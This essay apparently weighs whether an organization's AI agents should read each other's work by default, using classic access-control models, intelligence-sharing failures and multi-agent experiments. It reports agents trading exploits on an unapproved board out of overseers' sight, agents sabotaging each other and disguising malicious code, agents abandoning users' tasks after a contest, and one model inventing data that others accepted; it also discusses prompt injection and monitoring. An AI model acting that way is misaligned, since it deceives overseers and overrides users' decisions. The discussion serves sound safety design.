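# Should AI agents in one organization see each other's work by default?

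## What does it mean for agents to see each other's work, and what does a default decide?

An organization that runs many AI agents has to decide how much of each other's work they can read. Under an open default, agents can read each other's work unless someone has restricted it, while under a closed default they can read only what someone has given them access to. Companies and governments have long faced the same choice about their staff, but AI agents read far faster than people do and know only what they read about the organization. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies private information as one cause of miscoordination, deception and conflict between agents. Sharing also has risks, because it can spread mistakes and secrets along with useful notes.

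### Agents, contexts and workspaces

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides the loop into three steps: the model plans, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. A program called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. A coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that answers one question is not.

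An agent's context is the text available to it when it decides what to do next: its instructions, the exchange so far, the output of its tools, and any files or messages it has opened. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding (the tools and software around the model), and the model itself. If a company runs all its agents on one model with similar tools, the agents differ mostly in what each can read.

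*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes formally how an agent's actions depend on what it sees and remembers. At each step, the agent receives an observation *o* = *O*(*s*, *h*, *Q*), where *s* is the state of the environment, *Q* is the task, and *h* is the part of the history visible to that agent. This history may include tool outputs, partial reasoning, the state of a shared workspace or other agents' contributions. The agent then takes an action *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *m* is what it has retrieved from memory and π is the rule that turns these inputs into an action. A visibility setting changes both *h* and the store from which *m* comes, so changing a permission can make the same model act differently on the same task.

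An agent can have permission to read a page and never read it. If it has access to a million pages, it has to search them and bring a few into its context, and a page that never gets there has no effect on what the agent does.

Most organizations seem to end up with shared workspaces without designing them. A shared workspace is any store that several agents read and write, such as a repository, a database, a forum or a common memory. Reid and colleagues found that few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Agents working for different employees still came into contact through documents, calendars and codebases. Newer products make this contact more likely. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points to Slack channels where several vendors' agents work alongside a whole team, and to OpenAI's "dots", which give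 each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work on one codebase, and they produced a compiler of 100,000 lines. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents, so each of the 1,000 got its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. This isolation left the agents with no way to pass work along, so Anthropic gave them a shared repository for the proof files and a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

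### What there is to see

"Seeing another agent's work" can mean very different amounts of exposure. From least to most, one agent may be able to see:

1. That another agent exists. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, that lets one session list a user's other sessions and write to them. Vonk (2026), in *Your Claude Code sessions can now reach each other*, notes that only the written message travels, with no history or files attached.
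2. Its task. Claude Code also has "agent teams", whose members keep separate contexts but, according to Anthropic, can coordinate through a shared task list.
3. Its finished output. A subagent, which another agent starts for a side job, returns a result to its caller. The searching and false starts stay behind in the subagent's own context.
4. Its drafts and messages, as on a forum or in a group chat.
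5. Its log of actions: the commands it ran, the files it opened, and each handoff, meaning each time it passed work or information to another agent.
6. Its reasoning, the text the model produces on the way to an action. This text does not always match the strategy the model acts on, as Reid and colleagues caution, though they still count it among the best tools for monitoring.
7. The data and credentials it holds, such as customer records, passwords and access keys.

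The order is approximate. If an agent runs a command that prints a customer's record, the log then contains that record, so a company that opens its logs may also expose customer data it meant to keep closed. Credentials differ in kind from everything above them, because an agent that reads a colleague's password can act as that colleague. Reid and colleagues also advise against shared credentials because nobody can then trace an action back to the person answerable for it.

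An open default need not cover all seven levels. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how the company's teams make new communication channels public inside the company by default, so messages are open, but each agent has its own credentials and set of tools. This arrangement leaves room for least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its job requires.

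Reading and writing are separate permissions. When agent A reads agent B's work, B's confidential data and mistakes may reach A. So may a prompt injection, which is hostile text that B copied from something it read and that A then follows as an instruction. If A can write where B reads, A can influence B without seeing B's work.

Vonk lost an afternoon because two agents were working in one directory and could not see each other's work. One switched the directory to a different branch, a parallel version of the files, to finish a task. The other carried on, committed its changes and pushed them. The version-control program reported that everything was up to date, but the fix was on a branch nobody was looking at. Vonk then gave each agent its own working copy, which stopped them from writing to the same place, but neither could see the other's work still in progress.

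A shared store can also spread a false belief without any message. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

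An organization can let agents read widely while limiting where they write. Each agent in the Fermat project wrote on its own branch and submitted proofs to a common main branch, where a grader checked them. Their database was less restricted, since agents put notes there for the whole team to use.

### Peers and overseers

Other agents are only one audience. Peer visibility is what one agent can read of another agent's work. Overseer visibility is what people, and the monitoring systems that serve them, can read. An organization sets the two separately, which gives four arrangements:

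- Peers and overseers both see the work. Asana, which makes project-management software, runs agents with shared memory and work that everyone can see, according to Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026).
- Overseers see it and peers do not. Claude Code has an "agent view", described by Anthropic as one screen from which a person can follow several independent sessions.
- Peers see it and overseers do not. OpenAI agents used a message board that nobody had approved to pick up exploits from other agents, an incident covered in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.
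- Nobody sees it. Reid and colleagues warn of subagents that keep running, invisible and ungoverned, after the agent that launched them has shut down.

The second arrangement matters to the argument over defaults because people can see everything while the agents see nothing of each other's work. The controls that Reid and colleagues propose fit this arrangement. They suggest a separate context for each task and for each person an agent serves, along with a full record of every agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs, tied to an identity for each running copy. Investigators need that record, but other agents don't need access to it.

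The Fermat experiment also used separate systems for sharing work and supervising agents. The agents shared work through the repository and the database. For supervision, according to Martin, one program screened each command and file change before allowing it, and another reviewed the team's actions offline. Anthropic could have removed the database and kept all of the monitoring, although the proof would probably have suffered.

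Anyone who defends peer visibility as an aid to supervision has to show more than that people need to know what is going on. Agents that read each other's work may report problems, or people may find a common channel easier to follow than sixty separate logs. Both are claims about how supervision works in practice, and either could be wrong. Overseer visibility is also limited, since agents can produce more than any human reviewer can read.

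### Why the default matters when exceptions are allowed

Either default allows exceptions. A company with an open default can close its payroll files, and one with a closed default can let its sales agents read the product plans. If people made every exception worth making, both companies would end up with the same permissions, and the default would hardly matter.

People mostly leave settings as they find them. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, against 50% when they had to sign up. In an experiment on organ donation, 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, so most of the difference came from people who would have said yes if made to answer. According to Columbia Business School's summary,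 a review that pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants found that people chose the preselected one of two options about 27% more often. White adds that later research has found smaller and less consistent effects. All of this work predates today's AI agents, and much of it concerns personal choices rather than a company's access settings, so it is evidence that companies will tend to keep the default but gives little indication of how strong that tendency will be.

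The default also determines who has to act to change access. Under a closed default, an agent that lacks a document, or the person responsible for that agent, has to request it. This works badly when neither knows that the document exists. As Anthropic puts it, "For an agent, if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." Under an open default, whoever holds the information has to notice that it is sensitive and restrict it. That person knows the document exists, but may not foresee what an agent could piece together by combining it with many others.

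The default also affects how easily a company can notice and correct mistakes. Refusing an agent a file produces an error that someone can notice. Too much access produces no error, and it can last for months before it does any harm. A closed default can also fail without an error, when an agent never learns that a useful file exists. Too little access is easier to correct, because a company can open a closed file at any time, while closing an open one doesn't remove what other agents have already copied into their notes and memories.

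Anthropic gives a practical argument for setting access in bulk. It reports that both people and agents had trouble deciding document by document and channel by channel what to share with whom. Its teams instead drew a few security boundaries around whole Slack workspaces, document libraries and sets of meeting transcripts, and let information flow freely inside each. The article offers examples rather than measurements, and it promotes a product that depends on agents having broad access. But the default it describes is clear. Access is open inside each boundary and closed outside it, so much depends on where the boundaries are drawn.

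### A company with sixty agents

A company might have 60 agents in ten teams of six, with one team answering customers, another running payroll, a third writing software, and so on. Each case where one agent can read another's work counts as one reading relation, so two agents that can read each other's work make two relations.

If all work is open, each of the 60 agents can read the work of 59 others, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 relations. If agents can read only their own team's work, each can read the work of five others, which gives 60 × 5 = 300, or about 8.5% of the open total. The dispute over the default is largely about the other 3,240 relations, which cross from one team to another. The gap widens as the company grows. If it doubles to 120 agents and keeps its teams at six, the open total rises to 14,280 and the team-only total to 600.

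These numbers are counts of permissions, and most of the 3,540 would go unused on a given day. They also cover only direct reading. If one agent is allowed to read the work of all ten teams and writes a weekly summary for everyone, a fact from payroll can reach the software team even though no software agent can open a payroll file. The count is therefore only a starting point for estimating the blast radius, which is everything that can be harmed once one agent makes an error or an attacker takes control of it.

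The company sets the permissions of all 60 agents, controls the systems they work on, and can shut any of them down. Reid and colleagues call this "singular governance", as distinct from arrangements in which several organizations share a set of rules, or in which agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The company still has this authority if an outside vendor supplies the model. But if a customer sends their own agent to deal with the company's support agent, the company no longer governs every agent in the system, and it may not notice.

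Agents under one organization's authority can still serve different purposes. Two agents in the same company may work for different employees who want the same computing budget, one of the situations Paliskara and colleagues studied. Under singular governance, though, one organization can decide what each of those agents may read, and can change that decision without anyone else's consent.

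## What do need-to-know rules and their failures teach?

Governments have long used need-to-know rules, which deny people access to secrets by default, and computer scientists began adapting these rules to programs in the 1970s. Many of the permissions an organization can set for an AI agent come from that work. The rules have failed by allowing too little access and by allowing too much. US agencies withheld information from each other before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2010 and 2013 two insiders with broad access passed large numbers of secret files to outsiders.

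### Clearances and compartments

In the US government, a person who wants to read a classified document must have a clearance, which an agency grants after judging the person eligible, and must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Under the need-to-know rule, the person must also need that particular document for an authorized task. Whoever holds the document has to check for this need, and should refuse an official with a Top Secret clearance who asks for a Top Secret file out of curiosity.

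Compartments divide secrets by source or subject as well as by level. In the Second World War, some documents were marked "Top Secret Ultra". "Top Secret" gave the level, and "Ultra" limited the readers to people admitted to that one secret. To join a compartment at an agency today, a person needs explicit permission, signs a further nondisclosure agreement and is listed in a register. A junior analyst can therefore have access to a compartment when a general with the same clearance does not.

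The rules also limit this secrecy. Agency heads must keep the number of specially restricted programs to a minimum and review each one every year. When lives are at risk, they may show secrets to people who would not normally qualify, as long as they promptly tell the agency that produced the information.

### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles that apply these ideas to computers. They give need-to-know as an example of least privilege in the opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. If a company runs a payroll agent and a customer-service agent under least privilege, the payroll agent can read timesheets and issue payments, the customer-service agent can read orders and send replies, and neither can open the other's files. This limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens investigations,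 because the company has only a few programs to audit if salaries leak.

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access closed by default. They argued that people in a large system will give some files too little thought, and the default will then determine who can read them. They also warned that information could pass between users through anything that many of them share. Information could also pass between agents through a shared task list, even if its designers meant it only for coordination.

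### Protecting secrets and preventing corruption

Least privilege does little to limit what an agent may do with a file after reading it. Bell and LaPadula began the mathematical model now named after them in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). The model gives every program and file a security level *L*. A program may read a file only if *L*(file) ≤ *L*(program), and may write to it only if *L*(program) ≤ *L*(file). The usual summary is "no reading up, no writing down".

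If the payroll agent has a high level and the customer-service agent a low one, the customer-service agent can't read payroll files, and the payroll agent can't write to any file at the customer-service agent's level. The ban on writing to a lower level is there in case the payroll agent misbehaves, though it seems excessive for one that behaves well. If someone hid an instruction in a timesheet for the payroll agent to post everyone's salary in the customer-service queue, the ban would block the post, but it would also block a harmless note about office hours.

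The Bell–LaPadula rules let the customer-service agent write to the more secret payroll agent, which leaves payroll exposed. A customer could send a prompt injection, and the customer-service agent could copy it into payroll's inbox. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) reversed the rules to protect against corruption. Each file gets an integrity level based on how much harm its corruption would do, and each program gets one based on how far it can be trusted. A program may read only at its own integrity level or above, and write only at its own level or below.

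For example, a release agent that publishes the company's software has high integrity, and a research agent that collects material from the web has low integrity. The research agent may read the release agent's code but can't change it, and the release agent can't read the research agent's notes. If an agent reads file 1 and writes to file 2, file 1's integrity must be at least as high as the agent's, and the agent's at least as high as file 2's. The same holds at every later step, so no chain of agents can carry text from a less trusted file into a more trusted one. This proof assumes that people assigned the integrity levels correctly.

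This strict policy makes a lot of material unreadable. The MITRE report also describes looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Once the release agent opens a research note, it can no longer publish. The report calls this behavior "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of its own work until it restarts.

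The "ring" policy lets a program read anything without penalty and restricts only writing. The agents in Anthropic's Fermat project worked roughly this way. The drawback is that each program must judge for itself whether what it reads is sound, and a language model that can mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction is poorly equipped to do so.

Even the strict policy can't stop an agent from making things up. Purdue University's lecture slides *Access Control* point out that a program must read a secret to leak it, but can introduce bad information without reading anything. In the AI Village case, o3 invented its contact list, and no limit on what it could read would have prevented that.

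A company might be tempted to give each agent a single label, high or low, for both secrecy and integrity. Ray (2018), in lecture slides on combining the two models, shows that this stops all information from flowing between levels:

| Action | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Low agent reads high agent's files | Forbidden | Allowed |
| High agent reads low agent's files | Allowed | Forbidden |
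| High agent writes to low agent's files | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Low agent writes to high agent's files | Allowed | Forbidden |

Every row contains a ban. The remedy is separate labels, which let an agent hold sensitive data without also counting as a reliable source.

### Access that depends on history

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), modeled a rule from finance that had the force of law in Britain. An analyst who has seen the secrets of Oil Company A may not see those of its competitor, Oil Company B, although the analyst could have started with either. The system groups competing companies into classes and records who has read what. A user may open a company's files only if they have already read about that company or have read nothing about any company in its class.

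This rule is not enough when there are two agents. Suppose agent 1 has read about Oil Company A and a bank, and agent 2 has read about Oil Company B and the same bank. Neither has broken the rule, but if agent 1 writes a fact about Oil Company A into the bank's file, agent 2 can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore added that a user may write to one company's file only if that user can read no undisguised data about any other company. Agent 1 could then read the files on Oil Company A and the bank but write to neither.

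Sandhu (1992) objected in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that the Chinese Wall model was too restrictive for practical use because it did not distinguish a human user from the programs running for that user. The objection matters more for AI agents, since one person may have dozens running.

### What withholding cost before September 11

The best-known case against need-to-know comes from the 9/11 Commission. *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the commission's 2004 report, describes several ways information failed to reach people who could have used it. In January 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The NSA had not distributed it, so someone had to ask for it, and nobody did. In other cases an agency distributed information only within a compartment, or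 could not share it when asked.

According to the 9/11 Commission, need-to-know assumes that it is possible "to know, in advance, who will need to use the information". An investigator looking for a pattern can't say which document will reveal it, and so can't show a need for that document. The Commission also blamed incentives. Officials risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much, but no penalty for sharing too little.

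The "need-to-share" culture that the Commission called for amounts to an open default for summaries and a closed one for details. The Commission wanted reports to omit their sources and methods and to begin with the most shareable version that was still meaningful. Any user could then ask for more detail, which they would get if the network's rules allowed it, and every query would leave a record. Agencies would keep their own databases, but officials elsewhere could search them.

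Because the Commission was studying a disaster, it saw what compartments had kept from investigators but not the leaks they had prevented. It also thought "information sharing" was too narrow a diagnosis, because no one had been in charge of each case, with authority to draw on every agency. After the attacks, officials passed around almost every reported threat, however doubtful, and the Commission found that this made coordination harder.

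Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization. It also led to the Information Sharing Environment, an effort to link agencies' systems and rules for exchanging information about terrorism. In March 2006, President Bush appointed a program manager to run it.

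Until June 2010, the US government's general secrecy rules required an agency to get permission before passing on another agency's secret document. The government then reversed that default for new documents. An agency could pass them to any other US agency whose readers had clearances and a need to know, unless the originating agency had marked them otherwise.

### What broad access cost in 2010 and 2013

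In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 State Department cables. The State Department had made the cables available on the military's secret network so that other agencies could use them. Manning had a clearance and legitimate access to the network, and used an automatic download program to collect the cables. No analyst in Iraq needed all those cables from embassies around the world, but no control limited analysts to the ones their tasks required.

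In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. Administrators can often read everything on the systems they maintain, whether or not they need to.

The government tightened access after each case. The State Department cut the military network off from its cable database. An executive order of October 2011 set up a task force on insider threats, but still directed agencies to share information as well as protect it. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced that some administrator work would require two people. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended such two-key controls in 1975, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" could expose protected information.

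Both disclosures are strong evidence against letting insiders read in bulk, but weaker evidence against the Commission's design, in which a reader starts with a summary and has to ask for the rest.

### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Secrecy rules for people are helped by how slowly people read. An official with access to a million files will open very few of them, but an agent can go through thousands during a task. Manning needed special software to do what an agent can do with its ordinary tools. Limits on how much is read for each task therefore matter more for agents than they did for employees. Speed also eases the Commission's problem, since an agent can search a large index and request a file within seconds. But an agent can't request a file it has no reason to think exists, so there is still a case for searchable summaries.

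Agents can also be copied, and a new copy starts with no reading history. Brewer and Nash anticipated a version of this problem. If their wall applied separately to each program a person ran, that person could read about both oil companies by using two programs. A company using agents therefore has to track the reading history of whoever collects the results, whether that is a person or a parent agent. Copying also makes walls easier to set up. Brewer and Nash's proof implies that a firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts. A company using agents needs five separate contexts, but one model can serve all five clients if the copies share no memory.

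The two-person rule works because two people seldom fall for the same trick. Two agents running on the same model might, so the second approval should come from a person, a different model or a conventional program. Vetting also changes, because the results of testing a model apply to every copy of it, while a background check covers only one employee. Any flaw that the test misses will also be in every copy.

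The comparison between agents and people is weakest for prompt injection. A clearance assumes that a trustworthy person stays trustworthy while reading, and officials do study enemy propaganda without changing sides, but one document can redirect an agent. The MITRE report advised against rating people separately for leaking and for sabotage because "Human behavior cannot be so neatly divided." An organization should rate agents separately for each risk, since an agent that reads email from strangers may never have leaked anything and still be a poor choice for releasing software. The low-water mark policy also looks more practical for agents than it did for the programs of 1977, because restarting an agent with a clean context usually takes little effort, and newer information-flow systems for agents use similar ideas.

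Logging works better for agents than for people. Brewer and Nash had to assume that users know only what they have opened on the computer, although analysts also learn things by talking to each other. The assumption is much closer to true for agents, which learn about the organization through their context, so rules based on reading history should work better for them. These rules still depend on a complete log, and agents can find other ways to communicate, as the OpenAI agents did when they used an unapproved message board. A person or program must also act on the log in time for it to prevent anything.

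An organization can withdraw an agent's permissions and delete its context at once, whereas an employer cannot make a person forget what they have read. Withdrawing access partway through a task can still cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if a file's owner suddenly realizes it is sensitive, letting the current user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may wreck the work. They also wanted systems to check permission at every access, and were wary of relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. Text already in an agent's context gets no further check. Deleting that context does not remove copies in other agents' notes or outside the organization, so for serious secrets it is still much safer to prevent the first reading.

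The Commission's point about incentives applies to the managers who set agents' permissions. A manager who grants access to a file that later leaks will have to explain the decision, but will probably never hear about it if agents spend a month without a document they needed. A company that keeps a closed default therefore needs someone whose job includes finding out what information its agents need but can't see.

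## How much better do agents work when they can see what the others are doing?

Agents that can read each other's work sometimes achieve far more than the same number of agents working apart, but sometimes they do no better. The gains tend to be largest when one agent can use what another has finished. They shrink when every agent already has the same information, or when agents act before reading what others have written. Few experiments change only visibility, so some of the most impressive results also reflect extra agents, a newer model or more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

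### Avoiding duplicated work

Agents that run on one model often have the same idea at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 of them together on building a game, 18 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic also asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those agents could talk to each other, but the ones with similar projects still ran into similar failures. A shared channel prevents duplication only if agents use it to divide the work.

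Agents on some teams start announcing their experiments without being told to. On one task in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), after one agent announced an experiment on the team's forum before running it, 88% of its teammates began doing the same. An agent that reads such a notice can try a different experiment.

Of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, its search for security flaws produced the largest difference between agents that shared a forum and agents that did not. In one arrangement, 45 agents, each with its own virtual computer, received the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. They used the forum to coordinate and review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which reports were valid and new. In the other, independent agents each searched a section of code that Anthropic had assigned. With the model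 Claude Mythos Preview, the forum team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

That is about ten flaws per million tokens with the forum and three without it. But roughly half of the forum team's flaws were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the cost per flaw similar. Much of the forum team's advantage came from being free to search anywhere. The experiment can't show whether the agents needed a forum to use that freedom well. Independent agents without assigned sections might have found the same places, though several of them would probably have searched each one.

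The forum team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens, so an organization that wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to run both kinds of search. The model also matters a great deal, since a forum team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Building on finished work

A large proof is well suited to sharing because any agent can use a theorem that another has already proved. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents lost track of the project in their first attempts, but those attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, according to Anthropic.

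The project recovered when the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. Agents could also search plain-language descriptions of the statements. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, says this let them reuse results they would otherwise have proved again. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days in August 2026, using about six billion output tokens and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

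The graph showed agents which of thousands of theorems to prove next. Permission to read every file would not have been enough for that. Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made them faster to check, so part of its benefit did not come from what the agents could see.

The 1,000-agent run, which Anthropic reported in November 2026, did not use Prove2Me. According to Martin, one lead assigned work to 999 helpers. The agents started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the proof route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. They ran on separate machines without internet access and reached the shared repository and database through a single gateway. The database could handle changes from all 1,000 agents at once.

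The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the August team. It used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it had many more agents, a newer model, and lemmas that the earlier team had already proved, so the comparison can't show how much the database contributed. The second run shows that a general-purpose database and repository were enough for a team of this size to build on its own work, without a researcher giving directions or a platform made for mathematics.

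### Noticing mistakes and conflicts

Finding a mistake early saves work for every agent that would have relied on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that during the August run, agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's planned argument, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the fourth day, an agent checked another's estimate that a lemma would take days and found that the lemma depended on a theorem the project expected to take months.

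Shared records can also fall behind the work. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to finish a major theorem. One agent had a shorter estimate by then, but the plan did not change until about 3:30 that afternoon. The agents finished the theorem at about 9:40 that evening.

Mistakes are harder to contain when agents edit the same things. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each team shared a forum and a code repository and ran on one of five Claude models. The 80-agent teams running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed code changes), respectively, but merged very few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

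Teams running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both worked on each other's files and merged most of what they wrote. Since every team had the same access, these differences came from how the models used it. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad and had incomprehensible interfaces, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality.

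In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had a virtual computer and shared a fourth, which held a program written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language, without telling it about the other two. The agents could see what was happening on the shared computer but not why, and they soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing each other's programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

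Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Agents running on Mythos 5 agreed to a truce in 98% of them, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Truces became possible when agents recognized that the others were following conflicting instructions. They often left apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. They would probably have done less damage if they had known each other's tasks from the start, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

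Knowing about the conflict didn't settle it, because the program could end up in only one language. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. This ended the conflict, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

Agents can also get in each other's way without being hostile. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents submitted work to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

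Anthropic suggests a forum where such agents could agree on rules. Simply showing each agent what the others are doing might make the crowding worse. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much agents knew about their peers in a set of economic games. More information usually helped or made no difference when each agent's interests matched the group's. When agents could crowd a resource or free-ride on others' contributions, information could spread behavior that benefited each agent but harmed the group. In the public-goods game, groups did best when agents had no information about each other.

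### Specializing

In the search for flaws, the forum team's agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. *Agensh* (2026) tracked how agents specialized as teams grew from 1 agent to 1,024, with every agent given the same prompt except for its ID number. At 32 agents, several would work on one contribution and some managed how the pieces fit together. At 128, agents took on specialties and followed standard procedures they had negotiated themselves. At 1,024, several agents shared each specialty. An agent can rely on a specialist only if it can find out who the specialist is, so even this limited visibility becomes more useful as a team grows.

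More specialists don't always help, however. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent directed up to 16 workers in recreating programs whose original code they could not see. Adding workers who investigated how the program behaved kept improving the result, but adding workers who wrote or tested code stopped helping once there were four. The investigators kept bringing the lead new facts, while additional coders split the program into more files for the lead to fit together.

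### Reading before acting

Agents that serve different people don't always use the information they are able to share. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for something limited. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages, and "silent" teams could not. The coordinator had every request in one context, which is close to the most visibility possible.

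In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget. In one example, they wanted 288 million tokens of work from a budget of 100 million. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible value without messages and 30% with them, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 2%, 12% and 32%. Messages raised the result at least fourfold, but teams that used them still scored less than half as much as the coordinator.

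Larger teams with messages also had more agents that did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Adding a lead told to rank jobs by value raised the scores of teams of 4 and 8 above the coordinator's. These teams could already communicate, but no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

Personal assistants had a different problem, which was that they often acted before reading their messages. They arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of cases, the agent placing the order either worked for that user or had been sent the request by another agent. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47–67% of cases, because messages waited in a queue while the agent went ahead. Agents honored the request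 56–68% of the time when it was in their context and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Claude team episodes with various changes. The table shows the share of reruns in which the team honored the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
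| No order while messages are unread, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failures disappeared without any change, as the first row shows. Making agents read their messages rescued about another 28% of Opus 5's failures and 32% of Sonnet 5's. Appointing a lead did almost nothing, though it had worked well for the shared budget. Samway and colleagues saw similar haste in their coding teams. When the lead could keep working while its workers ran, it often acted on partial results or finished before they did. This lowered performance by about six points unless the lead was instructed to collect every report.

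In a simulated clinic, agents that could all read and write shared patient notes tried to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. For four of the five models, teams without direct messages did as well as teams with them, or better. Opus 5's teams booked the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one in 81% of cases without messages, and in 69.5% with them. The shared notes seem to have given agents most of what they needed, and direct messages added little or made results worse.

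Missing information was not the main reason for Opus 5's failures in the clinic either. In scenarios that spread the facts about a patient over several calls, the responsible agent had every relevant fact for 57% of the patients that Opus 5's messaging teams failed, but still did not book the visit. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, finish before ending the call and use facts from other callers raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

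### How much of the gain comes from visibility

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* has the cleanest comparison that shows a large gain. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, ten agents sharing a forum scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Both groups had the same amount of time, so sharing is probably the reason for the ten-point difference. Most forum posts reported what an agent had tried and the score it had reached.

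The same study tested teams in which a manager assigned the work and collected reports, and the workers did not communicate with each other. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and independent agents, whatever their budget. An organization that hides agents' work from their peers and sends everything through one agent may therefore do worse than if its agents worked independently. Managers are not always harmful, though, since Samway and colleagues got better results from a lead and workers than from a single agent, at three to seven times the cost.

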